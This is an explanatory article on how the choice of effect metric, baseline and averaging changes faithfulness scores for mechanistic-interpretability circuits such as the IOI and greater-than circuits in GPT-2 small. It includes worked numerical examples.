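# How the choice of effect metric changes conclusions about circuit faithfulness

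## What is circuit faithfulness, and where does the effect metric enter the test?

In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained neural networks compute, a circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that is proposed to carry out a particular task. Researchers test the proposal by disabling everything outside the circuit (its complement), running the network again and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains. The more closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task, the more faithful it is.

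Researchers measure how much of the model's behavior remains using an effect metric, a number computed from the model's output. Several metrics are in common use, and they can make the same circuit seem more or less faithful.

### Tokens, logits and attention heads

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gap between two logits therefore determines the ratio of the two probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. If the logit of "Mary" is 3.56 higher than the logit of "John", then "Mary" is about 35 times as probable. The two probabilities could be 70% and 2%, or 7% and 0.2%, depending on the logits of the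 other tokens.

Much of the early work on circuits used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is much smaller than current models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can replace one head's output and then run the rest of the model.

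### The IOI circuit

The running example is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and model, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

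A model can solve the task with a simple procedure of finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others, called name mover heads, copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit uses these heads only at particular positions in the sentence and contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

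To test this account, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, which they first stated informally. A circuit is faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains all the nodes that the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no nodes that are irrelevant to it. They wanted more than faithfulness because the model has backup heads. When they disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference (the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one) fell by only 5%, since other heads took over the copying. A circuit without those backup heads might do the task well and still leave out part of the mechanism.

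All three criteria are computed from a single performance score, which Wang and colleagues call F and define as the average logit difference. In a post on the weaknesses of the three definitions, Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, leave F open and give accuracy as another possibility. The effect metric therefore influences completeness and minimality too, but its influence is easiest to follow in faithfulness.

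### One faithfulness test, step by step

For the IOI circuit the test ran as follows.

1. Choose the prompts. The clean prompts are IOI sentences. The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so that no name is the obvious answer.
2. Ablate the complement. The model runs on a clean prompt, but the researchers replace the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output over corrupted prompts from the same template. This is mean ablation. The average preserves whatever the corrupted prompts have in common, such as their grammar, and loses the information about which name is which. The MLPs stay in place throughout.
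3. Read the output. The ablated model produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, just as the intact model does.
4. Apply an effect metric. Here it is the logit difference, so two numbers per prompt are enough and the rest of the output plays no part.
5. Average over prompts. The full model's mean logit difference is 3.56. The circuit's mean falls short of it by 0.46, which leaves 3.10.
6. Normalise. Dividing 3.10 by 3.56 gives 87%, the headline figure for this circuit. The division makes the full model's value 100%, and it makes a logit difference of zero (no preference between the names) 0%.
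7. Declare the circuit faithful or not.

Other researchers compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages, which gives a different answer from averaging before normalising.

The last step, judging whether the score is high enough, is less strictly defined than the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues took 87% as support for their circuit, but they set no threshold, and the definition of faithfulness doesn't include one. Niels and Iván write that the gap between circuit and model should be small "for some definition of small". Calling a circuit faithful therefore depends on someone's judgment that its score is high enough.

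Researchers apply the metric, average the results and normalise them after the model has run. They could store the model's outputs once, change any of these three steps, and get a new score for the same circuit under the same intervention, which can change their conclusion about whether the circuit is faithful.

Ablation is a separate choice, or rather a bundle of them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six:

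- how finely to divide the model into components;
- whether to intervene on whole components, on the connections between them or on complete paths from input to output;
- what to put in place of the original activations (zeros, an average, noise, or values from another prompt);
- which token positions to cover;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement.

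Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier works and found that no two matched on all six choices. Such choices can change the score substantially. When they retested the IOI circuit by ablating individual connections instead of whole heads, its median score rose well above 100%, even though the metric was logit difference throughout. Isolating the metric's effect therefore requires holding the ablation fixed.

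### Which metric each early paper used

Wang and colleagues reported three measures of how well the intact GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. The mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of prompts, and the mean probability of the right name was 49%. The two percentages differ by 50 points because the model gives about half of the probability, on average, to tokens other than the right name, but very rarely ranks the wrong name above the right one. The researchers chose the logit difference for the faithfulness test.

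That metric requires one right token and one wrong token, but many tasks don't have exactly one of each. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit ending above 32 is valid. They added up the probabilities of all the valid endings and subtracted those of all the invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7% on this probability difference. To test their circuit, they fed the rest of the model a corrupted prompt in which the start year ended in 01, and the score fell to 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score.

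A model that always answered "99" would score very well on that metric without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second metric, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. The full model scored 6.0% on cutoff sharpness and the circuit scored 8%. In the same test, then, the circuit did somewhat worse than the full model on the first metric but separated valid from invalid years more sharply on the second.

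The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model without MLPs, whose task is to fill in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The researchers who found the circuit changed metrics between the search and the test. They used a logit difference to search for the important heads, but in their final check they counted how often the model chose the correct name. The full model was right 56% of the time and the circuit 42%, while guessing would have given 17%.

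Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted one metric that would work for many tasks. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output through the model's connections and cuts each one whose removal makes little difference. They measured this difference with KL divergence, which compares the full model's whole probability distribution over next tokens with the circuit's and is zero when the two are identical. This metric doesn't require anyone to specify right or wrong answers. The paper also lists the metrics from the earlier studies on which the team tested ACDC. These include logit difference, probability difference, negative log-probability for a task of completing repeated names, and mean squared error for two toy models with known algorithms.

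Later work has not settled on one metric. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) ran ACDC on IOI-style prompts with KL divergence as the primary metric, so studies of the IOI task no longer always use logit difference. According to the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC most commonly uses KL divergence, with task-specific metrics such as logit difference as the alternative.

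| Task | Effect metric | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (Wang and colleagues) | Logit difference | 3.56 | 3.10 |
| Greater-than (Hanna and colleagues) | Probability difference | 81.7% | 72.7% |
| Greater-than (Hanna and colleagues) | Cutoff sharpness | 6.0% | 8% |
| Docstring | Share of correct predictions | 56% | 42% |
| IOI (Conmy and colleagues) | KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.44 |
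| Greater-than (Conmy and colleagues) | KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.078 |

### Why the scores cannot be compared directly

Ranking the circuits in the table would mean very little because their scores use different metrics. The greater-than circuit keeps 89% of its model's probability difference, the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, and the docstring circuit keeps 75% of the correct predictions (42 out of 56).

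The metrics depend on different parts of the output. Suppose that ablation made GPT-2 small favour the word "the" over both names in an IOI sentence. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" could stay the same while the probability of "Mary" fell sharply and the KL divergence rose sharply. A count of correct predictions changes only when the top-ranked answer changes, so a circuit could lose most of the model's confidence on every prompt and still keep a perfect count.

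The percentages also depend on which score counts as complete failure. The docstring score of 75% uses 0% correct, but a model that had lost all knowledge of the task would still guess right 17% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the same circuit recovers 25 points out of 39, or 64%. KL divergence has a perfect score of zero but no fixed worst score, so the values of 0.44 and 0.078 can be converted to percentages only after someone decides which divergence counts as complete failure.

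Metrics also differ in what the circuit has to match. Logit difference, probability difference and accuracy measure success at the task, and a circuit can score higher than the full model on any of them, as the greater-than circuit did on cutoff sharpness. Conmy and colleagues regard this as a defect when an algorithm searches for circuits by maximizing such a metric, because it may find a circuit that performs the task better than the model and so misdescribes it. Under KL divergence, any departure from the full model's output counts against the circuit, even one that improves the answer.

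The studies also differ in ways other than the metric. Wang and colleagues replaced the complement's activations with averages, whereas Hanna and colleagues used values from a single corrupted prompt, and the docstring circuit belongs to a different model. If the IOI and greater-than circuits had both scored 87%, the agreement would have been a coincidence, because the two scores used different scales and interventions. To isolate the effect of the metric, one has to ablate the complement of a single circuit in a single way and score the same outputs with several metrics.

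## What does each metric measure, and how can two metrics disagree about one circuit?

When the circuit, prompts and ablation are held fixed, every metric in this section is computed from the same stored logits, so any disagreement between two metrics comes only from how they are calculated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists three common kinds: the raw probability or logit of the correct token, the logit difference, and KL divergence. Accuracy is a fourth, and some recent work uses only accuracy.

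In the formulas below, z(t) is the logit of token t, c is the correct token, and w is the chosen wrong token, often called the distractor. P(t) is the full model's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the circuit's. Logarithms are natural, so KL divergence is in nats.

### Logit difference

The definition is a subtraction:

LD = z(c) − z(w)

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. This second term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows. The logit difference between tokens c and w therefore equals log(P(c)/P(w)), the form that *Distilled Circuits* (2025) gives.

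The logit difference stays constant when the logits of the two tokens it compares change equally, and it ignores changes to the logits of all other tokens. This is partly deliberate. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names. The head helps the model produce a name after "John gave a drink to", but it doesn't affect which name, so they would leave it out of the IOI circuit. The logit difference cancels the head's contribution. Anyone who considers predicting that a name comes next to be part of the task will want a metric that changes when the head is removed.

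The logit difference also suits transformers because they sum their components' outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the logit difference is nearly a linear function of this sum, though a rescaling step called layer norm keeps it from being exactly linear. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on what that probability was beforehand.

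The logit difference rises if the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's falls, so it doesn't show which of the two changed. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a case where this misleads. A corrupted prompt tends to leave the model favouring the wrong answer, which makes the logit difference negative. An intervention that merely scrambles the output, pushing it towards equal probabilities, lowers the wrong answer's logit more than the right one's. The logit difference then rises towards zero, which looks like partial repair. They suggest checking the two tokens separately.

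A circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a logit difference of 4.11 for the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues when every other head is set to its value on corrupted prompts, compared with 3.55 for the full model. When Conmy and colleagues ran an early version of ACDC that maximised logit difference, the subgraph's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run as the subgraph shrank.

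The formula also doesn't specify which token w should be. For IOI, the obvious choice is the other name. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the answer to the corrupted prompt, but scores only the first token of answers that span several, such as some country names. Two countries whose names begin with the same token would then count as the same answer. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) subtracts the highest logit among the wrong capital letters. This difference falls when a third letter overtakes the right one, while a difference from a fixed wrong letter might not change. It is still unaffected by the logits of tokens other than the 26 capitals.

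When many answers are acceptable, one can sum the logits on each side. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes this for subject-verb agreement, subtracting the summed logits of all the plural verbs from those of all the singular ones. This is risky if the two sets differ in size, because the score can then change even when no probability does. For example, a greater-than prompt with start year 32 has 67 valid endings and 33 invalid ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the score by 34 but leave every probability unchanged. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues use the logit difference where each side is a single token and a difference of summed probabilities elsewhere.

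### Probability and log-probability of the correct token

The probability of the correct token depends on every logit:

P(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(t)

Suppose first that only two tokens have any appreciable probability, the correct one and the distractor. Dividing top and bottom by exp z(c) gives

P(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD)) = sigmoid(LD)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1−p), where p is the probability. The slope is 0.25 at a logit difference of 0, about 0.045 at 3, and about 0.0025 at 6. The same small change in logit difference therefore moves the probability about a hundred times less at 6 than at 0.

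This flattening is called saturation, and it can make a damaged circuit look intact. If the full model has a logit difference of 6 and the circuit has 3, the circuit has lost half the logit difference, but the probability of the right answer has only fallen from 99.8% to 95.3%. Where the curve is steep, a smaller change in logit difference can change the probability much more. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. With two candidates, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 takes the probability from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%.

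When more than two tokens are plausible, the formula still holds if z(w) is replaced by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. This makes a large difference for IOI. A logit difference of 3.56 would mean a probability of 97% if "John" were the only alternative to "Mary", but GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%. On a typical IOI prompt, the probability may well be on the steep part of its curve, so saturation is less of a concern than the logit difference alone suggests.

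The probability curve is also flat near zero. Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on corrupted IOI prompts, restored one head at a time to its clean value, and measured the change in the probability of the original answer. When the corruption swapped the names, that probability averaged 0.03 before any head was restored, so restoring a head that works against that answer could lower the average by at most 0.03. With three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005 and could hardly fall at all. The logit difference has no lower bound and still registered these harmful heads. Similarly, once ablation in a circuit test has pushed the probability of the correct answer close to zero, further damage hardly changes it.

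Taking the logarithm removes the floor. The log-probability is

log P(c) = z(c) − log Σ exp z(t)

and its slope in the two-candidate case is 1 − p. That is 0.5 at a logit difference of 0 and about 0.95 at −3, so damage to an already poor answer continues to count. At the top the slope shrinks to 0.047 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6, much as it does for the probability. (The log-probability with its sign reversed is the prediction loss, which has its own section below.)

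Heimersheim and Nanda plot the metrics for an experiment that patches successive layers of GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly while the probability jumps. The log-probability levels off after that layer, and the probability does so soon afterwards. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 and is otherwise flat. Where a reader locates the important step would therefore depend on which curve they saw.

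Neither form of the metric depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. If the right answer stays at 49%, both forms have the same value whether the other 51% is on "the", "John" or nonsense. They also can't distinguish a circuit that raises the probability of "Mary" in particular from one that raises all names, or a circuit that raises the right answer from one that suppresses its competitors.

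Papers use "probability difference" for different quantities. Hanna and colleagues use it for the gap in probability between the valid and invalid years. The sparse-autoencoder paper uses it for the ratio of the two names' probabilities. The acronym paper converts its average logit difference of 2.22 into a probability difference of about 90.2%. That figure is sigmoid(2.22), which would be the probability of the right letter if only one other letter were possible. The gap between the two letters' probabilities would then be about 80 percentage points.

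### Top-k accuracy

Top-k accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token has one of the k highest logits. With k = 1, it is plain accuracy. Each prompt scores 0 or 1, so a change in the logits affects the score only if it moves the correct token into or out of the top k. A circuit that ranked the correct token just outside the top k on every prompt would score zero.

Accuracy depends on which tokens are compared as much as on k. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest logit within a fixed list of candidates. The list contains the two names for IOI, and the correct argument plus 13 distractors for the docstring task. With two candidates, accuracy depends only on the sign of the logit difference, so it also ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Over the full vocabulary, the answer would be marked wrong if a token such as "the" had the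 highest logit.

Metrics also differ in what they compare the circuit's answer with. Most accuracy figures use the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues use the model's own answer, right or wrong, because a circuit is supposed to explain the model. They then separate the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues scores 0.956 on normalised logit difference and agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly. It agrees with the model on 15.2% of the prompts that the model gets wrong, and picks the right name on the rest.

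This would barely show up in overall accuracy, because the errors are rare. On another test set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, so a circuit that reproduced none of them would lose less than one percentage point of total agreement.

A circuit can be nearly as accurate as the full model on average across a task without matching it on every subset of prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful if it is nearly as accurate as the full model on prompts drawn from the task. It then claims that a circuit faithful on the whole task is faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset of it. But on the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, the model's accuracy is zero and the IOI circuit's is about 85%.

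### KL divergence

The formula for KL divergence is a sum over the whole vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

Conmy and colleagues compute the KL divergence from the full model to the circuit. Zhang and Nanda compute it in the same direction, with the clean run in place of the full model. It is never negative.

KL(P‖Q) weights each token's term by P(t), so tokens that are likely under the full model count most. The reverse direction, KL(Q‖P), weights by the circuit's probabilities and is large when the circuit favours tokens that are unlikely under the full model. The choice of direction can change how circuits rank. Suppose the full model assigns 90% and 10% to two tokens. An overconfident circuit that assigns 99.9% and 0.1% has a KL(P‖Q) of 0.37 and a KL(Q‖P) of 0.10. For an underconfident circuit that assigns 70% and 30%, the values are 0.12 and 0.15. The underconfident circuit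 is therefore closer to the full model under KL(P‖Q) but further from it under KL(Q‖P).

Since KL sums over every token, it also rises for changes that have nothing to do with the task. Take an IOI prompt on which the model gives 49% to "Mary", 1% to "John", and 25% each to "the" and "her". A circuit that keeps both names' probabilities the same but moves "the" to 45% and "her" to 5% has a KL of about 0.26, even though its logit difference, probability and log-probability all match the model's exactly. The 0.26 is an error in the circuit only if the circuit was meant to explain the choice between "the" and "her".

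KL covers every token, but changes to tokens that the full model gives very low probability add almost nothing to it, and the distractor is often such a token. For example, the full model might give the right answer 99% and the distractor 0.1%. If the circuit keeps the right answer at 99% but lowers the distractor to 0.001%, with the difference going to other tokens, the logit difference rises from 6.9 to 11.5, while KL is only about 0.004.

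### Where KL breaks down in practice

In theory, softmax gives every token a probability above zero, but on a computer a small enough exponential underflows, meaning it rounds to exactly zero. If the circuit's probability for a token becomes zero while the model's stays positive, that token's term in the KL divergence, P(t) log(P(t)/0), is infinite. One such token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands makes the whole sum infinite. Wu and colleagues report underflow in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic with Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They therefore left KL out of their main results, though the KL experiments they did run led to no qualitatively different conclusions.

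Lower precision makes underflow far more common. With 16-bit numbers, a probability underflows when its logit is about 17 below the top one, compared with about 104 for 32-bit numbers. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, with compressed copies of itself in 16-bit arithmetic. About 38% of the probabilities underflowed, and a standard function in PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use, returned infinity for nearly every position in the text. Researchers who have kept the logits can avoid these calculation errors by computing the divergence from them instead of from rounded probabilities, as the paper recommends.

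A second numerical problem affects very small divergences. When the circuit's logits differ only slightly from the model's, KL is approximately half the variance of the differences, weighted by P. Halving the differences divides KL by about four, so it soon falls below the calculation's rounding error as they shrink. Yang and colleagues scored each edge (a connection between components) in several models by the KL from ablating that edge alone, and checked the scores against 64-bit values. In 32-bit arithmetic, 19% of the scores for IOI on GPT-2 small were negative or off by more than 10%. The figure was 46% for greater-than on the same model and 59% for IOI on GPT-2 medium.

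Nearly all of these errors were in scores below about one millionth, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges remained the same. At this precision, the errors can therefore change which minor edges survive a search, but the whole-circuit divergences of 0.44 and 0.078 from Conmy and colleagues are far above the range where the errors occur. In 16-bit arithmetic, the errors also affected the highest-scoring edges. For IOI on GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the true top 1,000 edges remained in the top 1,000.

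The third difficulty arises when the model is almost certain of its answer, and more precise arithmetic won't remove it. With two candidate tokens, a fall in the logit difference from 0 to −1 gives a KL of 0.12, but an equal fall from 6 to 5 gives only 0.002. A fall from 6 to −6 gives almost 6. When the model is confident, KL therefore hardly changes as the circuit weakens, but it rises steeply once a different token becomes the most likely. An average over prompts may depend mostly on the few where that happens.

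*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports a similar instability in chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In that setting, "faithful" means that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Jia and colleagues blocked the answer's direct access to the prompt and measured the KL between the answer distributions with and without the block. On a model trained to repair code, the KL depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer, but it did not consistently rise or fall with certainty. A gradient-based measure varied more smoothly. They attribute the KL's instability to comparing sharply peaked distributions. That explanation is not specific to chain-of-thought, so circuits for tasks on which the model is nearly certain could plausibly show the same behaviour, but their experiment did not test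 this.

### Two circuits that change places

A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show two metrics ranking two circuits in opposite orders. Suppose the tokens are "Mary" (correct), "John" (the distractor), "the" and "her", and the full model's logits for them are 5, 2, 1 and 0, in that order. The two circuits produce the outputs below.

| | Full model | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
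| Logits | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 2, −1, 3, 2 | 4, 2.5, 1, 0 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of logit difference recovered | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.07 | −1.56 | −0.26 |
| Top-ranked token | "Mary" | "the" | "Mary" |
| Preferred name | "Mary" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| KL from full model to circuit | 0 | 1.37 | 0.09 |
| KL from circuit to full model | 0 | 2.41 | 0.13 |

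For circuit 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 0.37, 20.09 and 7.39, which add up to 35.23, so the probability of "Mary" is 7.39/35.23, or 0.21. In the KL sum, "Mary" contributes 0.930 × log(0.930/0.210), or 1.39. "John" adds 0.07, and the other two tokens subtract 0.06 and 0.02 because the circuit gives them more probability than the model does.

Circuit 1 is perfect by logit difference, while circuit 2 has lost half of the effect. Circuit 2 is clearly better by probability, log-probability, full-vocabulary accuracy and KL in either direction. Accuracy restricted to the two names is the same for both. Circuit 1 lowers the logits of both names by 3 and raises those of both other words by 2, so it keeps the full preference for "Mary" over "John" but no longer predicts that a name comes next. Circuit 2 still predicts a name, but with a weaker preference for "Mary". Circuit 1 therefore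 supports the claim that a circuit selects between the names, but it is a poor account of how the model comes to output "Mary".

The example is artificial, but Zhang and colleagues measured a similar divergence. For the docstring circuit under mean ablation, they computed the correct argument's lead over the strongest wrong candidate, averaged it over prompts and normalised it. The circuit scored 1.017, slightly above the full model. Yet its answer matched the model's on only 77% of the prompts that the model gets right. The average lead can stay the same while the lead changes sign on many prompts, and accuracy depends only on the sign.

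Heimersheim and Nanda think that the choice of metric matters less when researchers are confirming a circuit than when they are searching for one, because confirmation is close to a yes-or-no question on which all the metrics should agree. They must agree for a perfect circuit, since if KL is zero on every prompt, the two distributions are identical, and so is anything computed from them. A small KL also limits the change in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, no token's probability can differ by more than the square root of KL/2. For circuit 2 that bound is 0.21, and the actual change in the probability of "Mary" is 0.16. A small KL does not limit the change in logit difference in the same way, which can be several units while KL stays near zero if the distractor has a low enough probability. A circuit can also match the logit difference exactly on every prompt and still have an arbitrarily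 large KL.

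## How do normalisation and averaging change the score?

An effect metric gives one raw number per prompt, such as a logit difference of 2.4. To turn these numbers into a score like 87%, researchers have to decide which raw values count as 0% and 100%, and whether to average over the prompts before or after normalising.

### What counts as 0%

The usual normalised scores share one form:

score = (m(C) − b) / (m(N) − b)

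Here m(C) is the circuit's value on the metric, m(N) is the full model's, and b is the baseline value that counts as 0%. The full model always counts as 100%, so the conventions differ only in their choice of b.

Wang and colleagues set b to zero, which makes the score a plain ratio, m(C)/m(N).

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtracted a floor instead. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and measured how well it did with every component mean-ablated. They call this fully ablated model the empty circuit, written ∅, and define faithfulness as

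(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where each m is already an average over the dataset. The averaged activations still carry information about the task in general, but none about the particular prompt. The floor is therefore the performance that the model would have with no circuit at all. One of their circuits, with 86 nodes, scored 0.21, so it closed about a fifth of the distance between the floor and the full model.

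Another option is to use the model's value on the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Zhang and Nanda scale logit differences this way when they restore one component at a time in a corrupted run. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) apply the same scale to whole circuits to compare six tasks whose metrics have different ranges. They ablate everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. With this kind of ablation, a circuit with no edges reproduces the corrupted run, so the floor equals the corrupted baseline.

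Researchers can also leave the gap m(N) − m(C) unnormalised, in the metric's own units. The table applies all four conventions to a full model with a logit difference of 3.0 and a circuit with a logit difference of 2.4.

| Convention | Value that counts as 0% | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised gap | None | 3.0 − 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Plain ratio | 0 | 2.4 / 3.0 | 80% |
| Ratio above a floor | 0.6 | 1.8 / 2.4 | 75% |
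| Corrupted to clean | −3.0 | 5.4 / 6.0 | 90% |

Rearranging the formula shows why the percentages differ:

score = 1 − (m(N) − m(C)) / (m(N) − b)

The gap is 0.6 in every row, but it is divided by a range of 3.0, 2.4 or 6.0, so it lowers the score by 20, 25 or 10 percentage points. A lower baseline makes any gap look smaller. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. This circuit would meet that target only with the corrupted baseline.

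The name of a convention doesn't fix its baseline either. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda swap the names, which pushes the logit difference well below zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov replace the repeated name with a third one, which leaves the two original names about equally likely. Their baseline is therefore close to zero, and on their scale the circuit in the table would score about 80%, the same as the plain ratio. (In a real test, the corrupted prompts often supply the replacement activations too, so changing them would also change the circuit's 2.4. Keeping it at 2.4 isolates the effect of the scale.)

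The floor can also be close to zero. If full ablation removes everything that differs between prompts, the model gives the same output for every prompt. On a balanced dataset, where each answer is right as often as it is wrong, the average logit difference is then zero, so subtracting the floor changes nothing. If the correct verb is singular in most prompts, the averaged activations may favour singular verbs, which would raise the floor. With a plain ratio, that preference would count towards the circuit's score.

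These conventions cannot change which of two circuits scores higher if both are tested on the same model with the same baseline and averages are taken before dividing, because each score is then a linear function of m(C). They can change whether a circuit passes a threshold and how results compare between tasks or models, where the baselines differ.

### Scores above 100% and below 0%

Zhang and Nanda note that their scaled effect typically lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range. A score above 1 (100%) means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for example because it leaves out heads that lower the logit of the correct name. A circuit that scores 120% is as far from the model as one that scores 80%. Wu and colleagues therefore report unfaithfulness, |1 − score|, which treats the two errors alike.

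The meaning of a negative score depends on the baseline. With the plain ratio, a negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong answer, if the full model prefers the right one. With a floor, it means only that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. In the worked case, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.3 would still favour the right name, but it would score −12.5% above the floor of 0.6. The same circuit would score 10% with the plain ratio and 55% with the corrupted baseline of −3.0. With the corrupted baseline, even a circuit with no preference scores 50%, which a reader could easily take to mean that it contains half of the mechanism.

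The plain ratio's sign reverses on prompts where the full model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, because the denominator is then negative. If the model's logit difference is −2 and the circuit's is −3, the score is 150%, although the circuit is further from the right answer. If the model's is −0.1 and the circuit's is 1, the score is −1,000%, although the circuit is right. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit on about 0.7% of IOI prompts. These prompts hardly affect a ratio of averages, but they can distort an average of ratios.

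### Normalising KL divergence

To express KL divergence as a percentage, researchers only have to choose the value that counts as 0%. Zhang and Nanda subtract the patched run's KL from the corrupted run's and leave the result in nats. Dividing that difference by the corrupted run's KL would turn it into a share. For a circuit test, with P as the full model's distribution, Q as the circuit's and B as the baseline run's, the share is

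1 − KL(P‖Q) / KL(P‖B)

This is the general formula with m set to minus the KL. It can't exceed 100%, because KL is never negative, but it falls below zero if the circuit is further from the full model than the baseline is. (Loss recovered, covered in the next section, applies the same kind of scaling to prediction loss.)

The choice of baseline can also have a large effect. In the four-token example from the previous section, circuit 1 had a KL of 1.37 and circuit 2 had a KL of 0.09. If the baseline run gives all four tokens equal probability, its KL is 1.08, and the two circuits score −27% and 92%. If it instead swaps the logits of "Mary" and "John", its KL is 2.65, and they score 48% and 97%. Circuit 1 therefore looks worse than a uniform guess with the first baseline and about half faithful with the second. If arithmetic underflow made the baseline's KL infinite, every circuit with a finite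 KL would score 100%.

### Scores for a whole range of circuit sizes

Search algorithms usually rank a model's edges by importance, and the researcher chooses how many to keep, so the score for one circuit depends partly on that choice. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, instead score each method over many circuit sizes. They normalise their metric, the logit difference, with the empty-circuit floor of Marks and colleagues. They preferred this ratio to a plain difference because it gives the values 0 and 1 a meaning.

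Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two separate aims. Some wanted components that help the model do the task, while others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. The benchmark has a score for each aim. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, they are

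- integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk, the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better;
- integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Mueller and colleagues approximate them by measuring f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines.

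If a method's circuits scored 1.2 at every size, its CPR would be 1.2 and its CMD 0.2. If they scored 0.8 at every size, its CPR would be 0.8 and its CMD would still be 0.2. A CPR of 1 doesn't mean the circuits match the model, since scores of 1.2 over half the range and 0.8 over the other half also average to 1.

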